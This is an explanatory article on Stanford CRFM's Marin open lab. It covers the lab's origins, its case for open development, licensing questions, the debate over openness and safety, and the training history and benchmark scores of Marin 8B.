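# Marin's founding at Stanford and its launch as an "open lab" in 2025

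## Stanford's earlier foundation model work and how Marin grew out of it

Marin is a project for building AI models in public. Its members publish their code, training data and experiments, including the failed ones. Percy Liang, a professor of computer science at Stanford University, and the research engineer David Hall started it in 2024 at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). They announced Marin as an "open lab" on 19 May 2025, together with its first language model, Marin 8B.

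*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data and that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 are the best-known kind. A foundation model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are adjusted during training. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Most of the adjusting happens in pretraining, when the model learns to predict missing or following words in a large amount of unlabeled text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples for a particular job, such as answering medical questions. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and fine-tune it, but can't tell from them what text the developers used or what they tried and dropped.

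Developers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tokenizers, the programs that split the text, can divide the same word differently. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "photosynthesis" into "photos" and "ynthesis", while one that CRFM made for biomedical text keeps the word whole. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MedQA, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions from practice exams for the US medical licence, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right.

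### CRFM before Marin

CRFM grew out of an informal group of students, faculty and researchers that formed at Stanford in March 2021. Its first major work was the 2021 report, which gave the field its name. More than 100 people wrote the report's 26 sections, which range from robotics to law and economics. Liang conceived the framing and led the writing with Rishi Bommasani. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished in itself, but other people build on it and what they build inherits its flaws. Two years later, *Year in Review 2022* (Wornow, Bhaskhar and colleagues, 2023) reported that the centre had over 35 faculty and 140 students from more than 15 departments.

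One part of the 2021 report comes close to making the case for a project like Marin. Bommasani and colleagues observed that publishing code and datasets had become normal in deep learning, and that foundation models were reversing this. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's weights and let only a limited number of people query the model. Researchers could download some models, such as Google's BERT, but hardly any could afford to train one.

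Universities could train small models, but some abilities had appeared only in large ones. The report's example is in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from the prompt alone, which researchers cannot study if their models are too small. Universities could also examine the models that companies had released, but this was more useful for finding defects than for designing an architecture or training objective that would avoid them. Bommasani and colleagues thought the field might need models quite unlike the existing ones, and that finding them would take "intense experimentation at scale". They looked to government funding and volunteers' machines for computing power, and expected the gap between private and open models to stay large or grow.

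In the short run CRFM put much of its effort into measuring models that others had built. For *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, or HELM, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) ran 30 language models from 12 organisations through 42 scenarios. A scenario is a task in a given domain and language, such as answering questions about news in English. On 16 core scenarios they set out to measure accuracy and six other things:

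- calibration, meaning whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right
- robustness to disturbances such as typing errors
- fairness
- bias
- toxicity
- efficiency

HELM measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations of scenario and metric. Before HELM, the average model had been tested on only 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some prominent models had no test in common. HELM raised that average to 96%. Liang and colleagues published every prompt they gave the models and every answer.

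They also found the open models of the day consistently less accurate than the rest. For some of the other models, they could not tell how much of the test material had been in the training data. In several cases the developer had disclosed neither the data nor its size, and even careful outside testing could not supply that information.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, labour, computing, testing and users. Researchers at Stanford and other universities introduced it in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) to get developers to share more, and for a while this seemed to work. The average score among ten companies in October 2023 was 37 out of 100. For the second edition, in May 2024, the team asked companies to submit reports, and the average rose to 58, largely because companies published things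 they had never published before. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, then found that it had fallen back to 40. Some of the fall may have come from revising the indicators and adding companies, but some came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, one of the better scorers, no longer disclosed its training compute and energy use, as it had in 2024. Participation was voluntary. The questions concerned a company's flagship model, and outsiders could not follow the experiments that had led to it.

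CRFM trained a few models of its own, mostly for particular fields. The best documented is PubMedGPT, soon renamed BioMedLM, which it built with the company MosaicML and released in December 2022. According to *BioMedLM* (2024), the team had in mind health organisations with little money and strict privacy rules, which often cannot use large commercial models. BioMedLM has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained only on biomedical abstracts and papers. Stanford CRFM (2022) reported that it trained on 300 billion tokens, using 128 Nvidia A100 graphics processors (GPUs) for about 6.25 days. That is about 19,200 GPU-hours, nearly the same as the roughly 19,500 that HELM used on open models alone.

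The collection of papers was small for a run of that length, so the model had to train on the same text many times. The team did not know beforehand whether this would help, but the model's predictions kept improving to the end. After fine-tuning, BioMedLM scored 50.3% on MedQA, and the next best system in the comparison scored 47.5%.

### Levanter

The team had used MosaicML's training software for BioMedLM. Hall, Zhou and Liang (2023) released their own package, Levanter, in June 2023. It was written in JAX, Google's library for numerical computing. They had found no existing package that was legible, scalable and reproducible enough for them.

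Legible code makes mistakes easier to catch. Training code works on tensors, which are arrays of numbers, and programmers usually refer to an array's dimensions by position. Hall and colleagues give an example with 128 predictions and 128 correct values. If the predictions are in a 128 by 1 column and the correct values are in a plain list, subtracting one from the other produces a 128 by 128 table of differences. The program computes the wrong result without raising an error. In Haliax, a companion library to Levanter, programmers name every dimension, which makes this mistake much harder to make and the code easier for someone new to it to read.

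They used "scalability" to mean running large models on many chips at once, whether GPUs or TPUs, Google's own AI chips. JAX ran well on TPUs, while they had found that the more common PyTorch library had uneven TPU support. Choosing JAX mattered later because Marin's first models ran on TPUs that Google lent.

To make training strictly reproducible, they made Levanter bitwise deterministic, meaning that the same code and data produce the same result down to the last binary digit. Training involves chance, for instance in the starting values of the weights and the order of the training data. Long runs on cheap or borrowed machines also stop repeatedly, because the owner can take the machines back at any moment (engineers call this preemption). With ordinary software, a restarted run may produce a slightly different model from an uninterrupted one. Levanter controls the random numbers and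 the order of the data, so a restarted run continues exactly as it would have without the interruption.

A research record that outsiders can check depends on deterministic software. Suppose a laboratory publishes the settings and log of a training run, and someone else repeats it and gets a slightly worse model. If the software is not deterministic, the difference could come from chance, a bug, or a step the laboratory forgot to record, and neither side can tell which. Deterministic software rules out chance, so they can look for the other causes. However, a result that repeats exactly may still be a lucky one that would disappear with different random numbers, and repeating a large run takes a large cluster, which few outsiders have.

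Kilaru and Hall (2025) report in *Stanford's Marin foundation model* that Marin 8B's training remained bit-for-bit reproducible across interruptions, even though the run moved between different kinds of TPU. They also mention that reproducibility lets researchers look up the data used at a given step without training anything, because Levanter's data store can return any batch of training data on request.

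### The start in 2024

In his *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026), Hall writes that he and Liang started Marin in 2024 to build a fully open-source model as good as Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta. Meta had published that model's weights but not its training data. "Fully open-source" meant releasing the data and the training code too. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes the goal more broadly as "radically open foundation models". Marin was announced in 2025, which is sometimes given as its founding date.

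Hall gives no month, but Marin's researchers keep charts and notes of their training runs on the website Weights & Biases, and the oldest entry in their list of reports there dates from 9 May 2024, a year and ten days before the launch. Meta didn't release Llama 3.1 until July 2024, so the target that Hall remembers must have taken its final form after the work had begun.

The early entries describe attempts to replicate existing models. On 15 July 2024 Hall opened *Olmo 7B Replication* to log an attempt to rebuild an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with the same tokenizer and dataset and an almost identical architecture. Marin's *DCLM Replication* followed in August and did the same for a model from DCLM, a research project on training data. It took five versions, and in the first the error kept jumping. The team lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the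 weights, then changed how the data was shuffled, and tried two values of an optimiser setting called beta2. The log concludes "beta2=0.95 important!" and, more tentatively, "higher lr might not matter?"

A GitHub discussion thread titled "Train a simple Dolma/Olmo baseline to flex the pipeline" suggests that the team rebuilt a model with known results to test its new software. According to Marin's own summary of its threads, this one was closed in October 2024. (The summary carries a warning that a language model wrote it, but it agrees with the log on the DCLM work.) Later that autumn the team moved on to choices for its own models, running sweeps over training settings in October and comparing three tokenizers in November. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists the Llama 3 tokenizer as the winner, and it was used in Marin 8B.

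Marin's *Tootsie 8B rewarm v1 ("adept-phoenix")*, a log from 14 March 2025, records a training run that started from a version of Marin 8B already trained on 4.8 trillion tokens.

These dates establish when the work happened, but the logs don't show whether outsiders could read them at the time. One log from 12 March, Marin's *Tootsie 8B cooldown v1 ("monumental-jellyfish")*, is still missing some charts because they belong to a private project.

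### Marin beside the earlier work

Marin kept much from CRFM's earlier work. Liang had led the 2021 report and HELM, and he and Hall had both worked on Levanter, the software Marin used to train its models. CRFM had also published raw material along with its conclusions before, including HELM's prompts and answers. The centre still trained on a company's machines, now Google's instead of MosaicML's.

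Before 2024, CRFM had mainly produced research on other developers' models, along with software and some specialised models like BioMedLM. Marin instead set out to build general-purpose language models that could compare with a large company's, which is much closer to the experimentation at scale that the 2021 report had called for.

Marin discloses more about its training than CRFM did with BioMedLM, and promises to disclose it sooner. CRFM announced BioMedLM once it was finished. The announcement was generous by industry standards, with the data source, the main settings and some examples of bad answers, but it recorded little about the training run except that it went smoothly. Marin's retrospective on the 8B run, also written afterward, covers five phases that nobody had planned, including the mistakes. The larger difference is in timing, because Marin promises on its page on the model-sharing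 site Hugging Face to document code, data, experiments and mistakes "all in real-time".

Before Marin, outsiders could add scenarios to HELM, contribute code to Levanter, or download BioMedLM and fine-tune it, but they had no part in deciding how CRFM trained a model. Marin invites anyone to join the research itself by trying out a new architecture, training algorithm or dataset. The response was slow. In October 2026, seventeen months after the launch, Ben Feuer, who had joined the project that year, wrote in *Post-Training in the Open* that Snowball was the first model to receive substantial contributions from researchers outside Stanford and Open Athena, the non-profit that Marin joined in 2025.

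## What the founders meant by an open lab, and their case for it

Marin's founders presented the project in their launch post, "Introducing Marin: An Open Lab for Building Foundation Models". Hall, Liang and other researchers from Stanford, Open Athena and the wider community wrote the post, according to *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. They wanted to find out whether people could still study and build foundation models together in public, as programmers do with open-source software, when a few companies hold most of the computing power and publish less and less about their methods.

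The founders used "open lab" to mean a lab that does its research in public as it happens. Marin tells newcomers on its Hugging Face page that every experiment has its own thread on GitHub, the site where programmers share and discuss code. Two months after the launch, Kilaru and Hall described the aim as expanding the meaning of "open" to include "the entire scientific process behind a model".

### Open weights, open source and open development

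Developers use the word "open" for quite different things. People can query closed models such as Claude and GPT only through a company's servers. Beyond that there are three degrees of openness:

| | What outsiders get | When | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The trained weights | After training | Llama, DeepSeek |
| Open source | Weights, training data and code, often with logs and intermediate versions | Mostly after training | BLOOM, Pythia, OLMo, LLM360's Amber |
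| Open development | All of that, plus plans, discussions and failed experiments, and a way to take part | While the work goes on | Marin |

Liang distinguished open-weight from open-source models before the launch, in an autumn 2024 interview with an investor's newsletter, Air Street Press' *Percy Liang on truly open AI*. Liang said Llama 3 was only an open-weight model, because an open-source model requires full information about the data and the code that processed it. DeepSeek's models don't meet that requirement either. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture for a Harvard course on AI safety, classes them and Llama as open-weight, and Marin, Pythia and OLMo as open-source. Lambert adds that there is no sharp boundary between the categories. Nvidia, for instance, releases much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models.

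Liang had practical reasons for wanting the training data. Fine-tuning a model on new text can make it lose skills it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and the risk is greater without the original data to mix back in. Outsiders also can't tell without the data whether a model was trained on the test questions, a problem that had already affected HELM. Liang had co-written a paper on 30 language models, which found that only nine came with enough information to tell. He also mentioned that GPT-4 had solved all the pre-2021 problems in a set from the programming site Codeforces but none of the newer ones.

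James Landay, the director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), made the same distinction two years later in HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026). He said of open weights, "That's not an open model. That's open distribution." Researchers who have only the weights cannot study, for example, how the training data shaped a model's cultural assumptions. Landay's definition is a little looser than Lambert's, because he would accept a thorough, auditable account of the data when a developer cannot release the data itself.

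Many projects before Marin had released more than their models' weights. In the 2024 interview, Liang named about ten, including Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and a model from LLM360. All of them had released code, weights, most of their intermediate versions and at least some of their data, and a few had released everything. In *OLMo & Friends*, a talk about Ai2's work, Soldaini described every component of OLMo as open, including the training data and code. BLOOM, from the BigScience research workshop, also had public logs.

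Huxiu concedes that Marin was not the first to show a training run live, but says it differs by making openness its normal way of working, rather than something that happens at release. This matters more to someone who wants to know why the developers chose one method over another. A team that documents its work afterwards already knows how everything turned out when it decides which failures to mention. Marin's researchers are supposed to write down what they expect before an experiment starts, when an outsider who spots a mistake can still do something about it. For many other purposes, such as studying how a certain kind of text affects a finished model, people can use OLMo as easily as Marin 8B.

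### The comparison with open-source software

The founders argued from the history of software. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Open-source software succeeded because anyone can contribute, and others judge the contribution on its merits.
2. AI models have no equivalent, even when their developers release the code and data.
3. The working methods that programmers use on GitHub can supply one.
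4. So people should develop AI models in that way.

Liang had already called for "Linux-style" development by many parties in the Air Street Press interview. He cited Linux's competition with Microsoft and Wikipedia's with the Encyclopaedia Britannica as reasons for optimism.

Open participation may not explain the success of open-source software, because much of that software depends on a small number of people and on funding. Quartz's *Open source projects that run the internet* describes maintainers who are often unpaid volunteers, or engineers whose employers lend their time because the software is too important to neglect. In *Roads and Bridges*, a report for the Ford Foundation, Eghbal asked why people keep contributing when nobody pays them. The founders' comparison still works if open participation was one of the causes of open source's success, but this evidence suggests that an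 open lab will also need paid staff.

A project that judges people by their contributions can end up trusting someone malicious. As Reinvantage recounts, someone using the name Jia Tan spent two and a half years earning the role of co-maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression library in nearly every version of Linux. Jia Tan then slipped in code that could have given its operators control of a sizeable share of the world's servers. An outside engineer, Andres Freund, found the code before it reached the production versions of Red Hat or Ubuntu. Defenders of open source can point out that Freund was able to inspect the code because it was public. Marin reviews code in a similar way, but a dataset of several trillion tokens is much harder to inspect than a compression library.

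The claim that AI models have no equivalent is mostly right. People do fine-tune, host and adapt models that others have trained, which Liang counts among the benefits of openness. But they are improving their own copies, and the original developer alone still chooses the data and architecture of the next model. BLOOM fits the claim less well, since researchers from many institutions built it together. But BigScience, the workshop that produced it, was organised around one model, while an open lab is supposed to carry on from one model to the next.

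The comparison with software is weakest on computing power. A programmer can often write and test a change on a laptop, but testing an idea for a better training method requires training models. Lambert made this point in *The American DeepSeek Project*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, where he called models "singular entities built with expensive resources and incredible focus". He thought open-source methods would bring much larger gains for agents, which combine existing models, than for the models themselves. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. Konwinski, who favours openness, adds that universities can hardly get access to the most advanced systems, even though these rest on the universities' own research.

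Marin lets people propose experiments without paying for the full run, so a student with one graphics card can, in principle, change how Marin trains a large model. Under Marin's guidelines for developers, a contributor first runs a very small version of the experiment on a local GPU and estimates what the full one would cost. Reviewers then look at the code, the small result and the estimate, and the full experiment goes ahead if they approve.

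This only works if small experiments reliably predict the results of large ones, and there is some evidence that they do. In 2026 Hall reported that Marin's researchers could predict the performance of models 300 times larger than their test models to within 0.2%. The error of a later 129-billion-parameter model was within 1% of their public prediction. Before training a 535-billion-parameter model that August, they trained four smaller ones, with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters. According to Huxiu, these revealed an abnormality that could have ruined the large run, and the team corrected it in time.

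Those test models used about 1% of the computing planned for the large one, which is still far more than a volunteer could provide. The large run needs about 2.7 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, so the tests took about 2.7 × 10²². By the common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token, CRFM's biomedical model, BioMedLM, took about 4.9 × 10²¹. The tests therefore needed more than five times as much computing as BioMedLM.

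The arrangement also gives Marin's reviewers a power that the maintainers of a software project don't have. If maintainers reject a programmer's change, the programmer can copy the project and continue alone (known as forking), and users can choose between the two versions. Anyone can copy Marin's code and data too, but a contributor whose experiment the reviewers reject has to find another cluster to run it on.

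The reviewers' time is limited as well. In its guide for contributors, Marin says it is unlikely to accept typo fixes, style changes or speculative rewrites. It accepts work done with AI coding agents, but not changes an agent made in one attempt, because Marin's own agents could do the same and checking such a change takes more work than making it. Since the launch, AI has made code easier to write, which helps newcomers take part but makes it harder for reviewers to keep up.

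Google's post on Marin 32B, a larger model that followed in 2025, contains another reply to the objection about resources. Large models usually have hundreds of authors, but on most days one person kept this run going. That is good evidence that a small team with good software can train a serious model, though not that it can do so without a large supply of chips, since Google was lending them. Feuer dates the arrival of outside contributors to the Snowball model of 2026. Such a slow start is what one would expect if the objection were right, although a new project may need time to attract people for other reasons.

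Even if an open lab can work, it might not keep up with companies that can sell what they make. *Open Weight Durability* (2026) argues that no company recovers the cost of training the large models it gives away. On this view, open releases depend on temporary conditions, such as overinvestment in AI, the prestige of releasing weights, and the lead of OpenAI and Anthropic. Rivals have less to protect while they are behind, so a Chinese lab that overtook the two companies would probably stop publishing its weights. Landay sees the same weakness as a reason for universities to do the work, because they can plan beyond the life of a product and pursue questions that bring in no revenue, though this leaves open who would pay them.

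In Interconnects, Lambert set the more modest goal of fully open models in 2027 that can do what the models of 2025 could. Marin has come fairly close, at least for models of moderate size. In October 2026 Feuer judged Snowball about as good as gpt-oss, an open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025. By Marin's own tests, it was nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. That may be close enough for research into how models work, but a company choosing a model for its product would probably want a newer one.

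### What the Apache licence covers

Kilaru and Hall wrote in July 2025 that Marin had released its models, data, code and tokenizer under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that lets people use, change and sell the material with few restrictions. That claim is too broad, because Marin applies the licence only to "the code and model" on the model card for Marin 8B, the page that accompanies the weights.

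Marin could not license most of its training data because the data came from other groups. According to Marin's retrospective, the first phase of training used only other groups' collections: 92.6% was DCLM's web text, 6.1% was computer code from StarCoder Data, and 1.3% was Proofpile 2, which is mostly mathematics and science. In the last long phase, 70% came from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC. Marin did prepare some datasets itself by converting Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and Stack Exchange questions into a cleaner format, but these remain under the licences of the original documents, according to the card for its 32B model. Marin also compiled a set of science questions, which is available under CC-BY-SA 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that requires anyone who shares an adapted version to use the same terms.

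The tokenizer's licence is also doubtful. Marin's version uses Llama 3's vocabulary and adds a template for formatting conversations. A Hugging Face staff member, philschmid, reposted Meta's original on the site as *meta-llama-3-tokenizer* and gave its licence as "llama3", Meta's own terms. Marin can put its additions under Apache 2.0, but repackaging Meta's work doesn't change the terms on it. It is legally unclear whether those terms cover the vocabulary, which is a list of word fragments.

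Someone who only wants to run Marin 8B can ignore most of this, but training another model on the same text requires checking the sources one by one. The data's licensing also affects how open Marin looks by different standards. One criterion of the OSAI Index, a website that assesses models for openness, is whether approved open-source licences cover an entire project, "including all data sources". Marin would have trouble meeting that criterion, as would almost any project that trains on web pages. Liang's definition requires full information about the data, which Marin provides.

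Access to the data may get harder in any case. Liang told Air Street Press that website owners had restricted 5–7% of previously available training data within a year, and 20–33% of the more valuable material, such as news and social media. A lab that lists every source publicly also gives up the protection from lawsuits that secrecy offers, which Liang cited as one reason companies keep quiet about their data.

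### The dispute over safety

Many people who worry about AI object to publishing weights at all. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it, and a user with some skill can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, block an account or withdraw the model.

In the same interview, Liang denied any trade-off between openness and safety and called openness "essential for safety". He gave three reasons. First, researchers had used Llama's weights for safety work that might not otherwise have happened. Second, outsiders can audit open systems, which he thought had made open-source software such as Linux more secure and more widely trusted. Third, openness keeps a small group from controlling the technology. He did not consider closed models a reliable alternative, because testers routinely got past their safeguards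 within hours.

The auditing argument is stronger for a project like Marin than for a company that releases only weights, because outsiders can search Marin's training data for the cause of a fault. But the comparison with Linux is imperfect, because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code to find and correct a faulty line. And while a correction to code goes out to users, releasing a better model doesn't remove the old one from the computers of people who want to misuse it.

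Liang also argued that there was little compelling evidence of marginal risk from open models. Marginal risk is the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing technology. If a model can write a fraudulent email, for example, its marginal risk is how much it helps a criminal who already has a search engine and a closed chatbot. According to Stanford HAI's *Foundation Models*, Stanford scholars urged the US government to consider marginal risk when it asked for comments on open weights in March 2024.

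This is a sensible way to compare risks, but the answer depends on the model and the date. Liang said that the evidence could change and that people should keep watching it. By August 2026 Chinese companies had released open-weight models, including Kimi K3, that came close to the best American ones, and Stanford HAI reported growing concern in Washington about cybersecurity and national security. Findings about 2024 models can't show how much risk these newer ones add. People also compare each release with existing technology, which includes earlier releases, so several small increases in risk could add up to a large one.

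Liang argued that people who believed the most catastrophic predictions shouldn't build models at all. That is consistent, but it doesn't address people who think a disaster is possible and want to be able to switch a model off. In 2026, an export-control order from the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. Landay saw this as a sign of how easily governments could turn access to closed models into a bargaining chip. The episode also supports people who want an off switch, because it shows that an authority can withdraw a closed model, which it could not do with the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

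*Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* argues that society has already failed if it must choose between unrestricted open weights and trust in a few private laboratories. It supports open science but doesn't regard open weights as a real solution unless someone deals with safety at the same time. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, by Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, criticises self-interest in the debate, including on the open side. It complains that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million in what looked like gifts tied to its own platform. Liang has an interest here too, as a co-founder of Together AI, which sells services for running and training open models.

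Marin did little about safety in its own first models. It states on the Marin 8B model card that the model "has not undergone any safety tuning or evaluation", that users can easily get harmful content out of it, and that it is not meant for fully autonomous use. The 32B model carries the same warning. NVIDIA (2025), which offered the conversational version of Marin 8B on its website, described it as a base on which others could build their own safety protocols.

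Marin 8B probably added little danger. It scored 66.6 on average in Marin's benchmark comparison, against 65.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone could already download. The same may not be true of Marin's larger models. If one of them turned out to be dangerous, the team could still withhold the final weights, but it would already have published the data and code for making it.

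## How an experiment runs in public, with Marin 8B as the example

Marin's launch post set out four steps for running an experiment, which Huxiu summarises as follows:

1. A researcher opens an issue, a public discussion thread on GitHub, and states the experiment's aim and hypothesis there.
2. The researcher writes the experiment as code and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change to Marin's shared code.
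3. Other people, including outsiders, can review the pull request.
4. Once the experiment starts, anyone can follow its measurements live on Weights & Biases.

The first step is called preregistration. Medical researchers also preregister clinical trials, so that they can't see the results first and then choose the most flattering one to report.

One Marin experiment tested whether Wikipedia articles converted to Markdown, a simple text format, would improve a model trained on them near the end of its run. Marin's index of experiments links to the thread (number 845), the charts and the stored data, and gives the conclusion as "No major improvement compared to control." The control was a similar run without the converted articles. Experiments with scientific papers and Stack Exchange questions ended the same way. Negative results like these can save other researchers from repeating a test.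 The index is incomplete because it covers only experiments with at least one run or report, and several entries have no conclusion. Another entry, on a filter for choosing good text, reports a promising result but notes that the work "seems like a loose end".

Outsiders comment on runs in progress. In 2025 Liang posted a chart of the loss (the error in predicting the next token) of Marin's 32B model. The loss kept jumping. Marin reports that some people declared the run doomed, while others the team trusted said privately that it was probably fine.

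Marin's software divides an experiment into steps, such as filtering web pages, splitting them into tokens, training a model and testing it. SourcePulse's *marin by marin-community* compares this to a Makefile, a file that specifies the order in which to build the parts of a program. Each step lists the earlier steps whose output it needs, and the software runs it only when they have finished. Two training runs can therefore use the same tokenized text and differ in a single setting. According to Google, the system records the settings, code versions, datasets, measurements and output files. Someone who doubts a score can trace it back to the raw text, and Levanter's determinism should let them repeat the training exactly if they have the chips. Any written reasons for the team's choices are in the GitHub threads, not in these records.

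### Where newcomers could start

Newcomers could begin with the speedrun, a competition with a public leaderboard. On its Hugging Face page, Marin asks entrants to find the fastest way to train a model to a given quality, and credits the idea to an earlier contest, the nanoGPT speedrun. In *Qwen 3 speedruns (QK Norm, Muon)*, Xu logged entries at four sizes, from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Xu reused the configurations of earlier Llama entries but replaced Llama's architecture with that of Qwen 3, a Chinese model. Because the configurations matched, readers could attribute a difference in loss to the architecture and check whether it persisted in larger models.

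The data browser is a website for looking through an experiment's stored records without installing anything. Many entries in Marin's index link to it, but some of these links may not last. For example, a report that Marin opened in December 2024 links to the browser through ngrok, a service programmers use to put something on their own computer online, usually for a short time.

People could contribute data through Marin's Datashop by uploading a dataset or writing a prompt that described the text they wanted. The team used Datashop to make a set of science questions for Marin 8B. A language model labelled a small sample of web text, the team trained a filter on those labels, and the filter picked out suitable text from the whole collection.

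### The five phases of Marin 8B

Marin kept a running account of the 8B model's training in GitHub issue 600. GitHub numbers issues in order, and a chart report from 11 December 2024 cites issue 654. The team had therefore probably opened issue 600 by then, five months before the launch. After the run, Marin wrote the retrospective, which is easier to follow than the issue.

The team gave Marin 8B the same architecture as Llama 3.1 8B and began with the best public data it knew of, expecting to change the recipe along the way. It called this the "Tootsie" process, after a sweet whose makers mix some of the previous day's batch into each new one. In the retrospective, Marin divides the run into five phases named after animals:

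| Phase | Tokens by the end | Main data | TPUs | Why it began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel | 2.7 trillion | DCLM web text, some code and mathematics | Two v5e-256 slices | Start of the run |
| Ocelot | 3.78 trillion | The same | One v4-2048 slice | The team gained access to a new cluster |
| Jellyfish | 4.78 trillion | Selected DCLM text, papers, mathematics | The same | DCLM text was running low |
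| Phoenix | 11.1 trillion | Nemotron-CC web text and code | The same | There was more time for training |
| Starling | 12.75 trillion | 70% Nemotron-CC, 30% sources chosen for quality | The same | Time was running out |

Jellyfish and Starling were "cooldowns", training phases in which the team added better text to the training data and gradually lowered the learning rate so that the model could settle. After Jellyfish, the team raised the learning rate again and continued training on new data. The team expected the loss to jump sharply, but it rose only briefly and then fell slightly below its level before the cooldown.

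Finding better text was harder than the team expected. They ran short cooldowns on a partly trained model, adding different data each time. Replacing 30% of the usual data with sources such as Wikipedia and scientific papers made the model better at predicting similar text but worse at benchmark tasks. The team suspected that these sources contain few multiple-choice questions, which are common on the wider web. The best mix was 70% ordinary data, 15% high-quality text and 15% FLAN, a Google collection of tasks written as instructions. Adding FLAN without the high-quality text gave worse results than using only ordinary data.

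Outsiders can also see where the team's choices went beyond its evidence. The Markdown collections made up 7% of the data in Starling, although they had brought no major improvement in the small tests. The team had created them partly because an earlier version of the model seemed worse at Markdown than Llama 8B.

Not counting side experiments, training Marin 8B took about 6 × 10²³ operations (6 operations per parameter per token × 8 billion parameters × 12.7 trillion tokens). That is roughly 125 times as many as BioMedLM took and a little under a quarter of the number planned for the 535B model.

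### Mistakes in the record

Marin warns that the retrospective may contain minor inaccuracies. For example, the retrospective gives the increase in batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each update to its weights) at the start of Ocelot as 50% in one place and threefold in another. The threefold figure is correct, since the published settings rose from about 4 million tokens per step to 12 million.

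Hall made a more serious mistake with the rotary embeddings, which let a model keep track of word order. During attention, the operation that relates tokens to each other, the software rotates pairs of the numbers that represent each token by an angle that depends on the token's position. The difference in angle between two tokens then reflects how far apart they are. Llama 3 uses slower rotations than Llama 2, which suits longer texts. Marin 8B was supposed to copy Llama 3, but Hall wrote that during Ocelot he noticed, "to my continued embarrassment", that it still had Llama 2's settings. By then it had been through about a fifth of its training. He changed the settings in the middle of the run, and the loss rose briefly. The team attributed the rise to the change without investigating further.

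Hall also reversed a calculation that averages the model's weights over time. Each training step pushes the weights about somewhat randomly, and an average over many steps smooths this out. At every step the software should have calculated

new average = 0.995 × old average + 0.005 × current weights

Swapping the two numbers made the "average" almost identical to the current weights, so the first tests showed hardly any difference between them. The mistake affected the team's measurements but not the training. After Hall corrected it, the averaged model predicted text slightly better, by a nearly constant amount. The team concluded that it learned little new from tracking the average.

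The hardest problem to diagnose came from a setting the team had left out. The model wasn't responding well to fine-tuning, and the team thought the learning rate might still be too high at the end of Jellyfish. The team lowered it to a tenth of that level over about 100 billion tokens. Fine-tuning improved, but the training loss, which should have kept falling, slowly rose. Resetting the optimiser, which adjusts the weights, didn't help. Neither did removing weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, or stopping the cooldown at a higher learning rate.

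The team then tracked the size of the weights throughout the model and found that those in the output layer were growing out of control. This layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so little stops the scores from drifting. Z-loss supplies a limit by adding a penalty to the loss:

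penalty = 0.0001 × (log Z)², where Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the scores

The z-loss penalty pulls log Z towards zero, which keeps the scores from growing too large. The team had left it out at first to keep things simple. Once they added it, the loss stopped rising. They used the penalty throughout Starling and later made it the default for all Marin models.

The lesson was useful again in 2026. Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that test models became unstable when trained for a long time without z-loss, even though a newer optimiser was already limiting the output layer's weights. The team kept z-loss for the 535B model, at the same strength as in Starling.

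The logs from the time record at least one mistake that the retrospective leaves out. Marin's *Tootsie 8B phoenix cooldown ("starling")* notes that the final run began from a slightly earlier saved version than intended, because the author had "messed the red one up", meaning the run drawn in red on the chart. The team must also have compiled at least some of its reports afterwards, despite the promise to document everything in real time. Marin opened its reports on Ocelot, the Jellyfish cooldown and several side runs on the same day, 12 March 2025, although these runs followed one another. Weights & Biases does collect the measurements themselves during training.

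### The launch scores

On the model card, Marin compares the 8B model with Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Marin ran all the tests itself with the same software. These are the average over 19 tests and some of the individual results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Marin 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 | | 66.6 | 65.3 | 64.9 |
| MMLU (5-shot) | Knowledge of many academic subjects | 67.6 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
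| MMLU Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 36.5 | 33.3 | 30.6 |
| ARC Challenge | School science | 63.1 | 58.9 | 60.7 |
| BBH | Difficult reasoning tasks | 50.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 61.3 | 56.8 | 67.6 |
| GPQA | Advanced science | 30.3 | 32.3 | 26.8 |
| WSC | What a pronoun refers to | 82.1 | 83.5 | 86.1 |

("5-shot" means that the model sees five worked examples first.)

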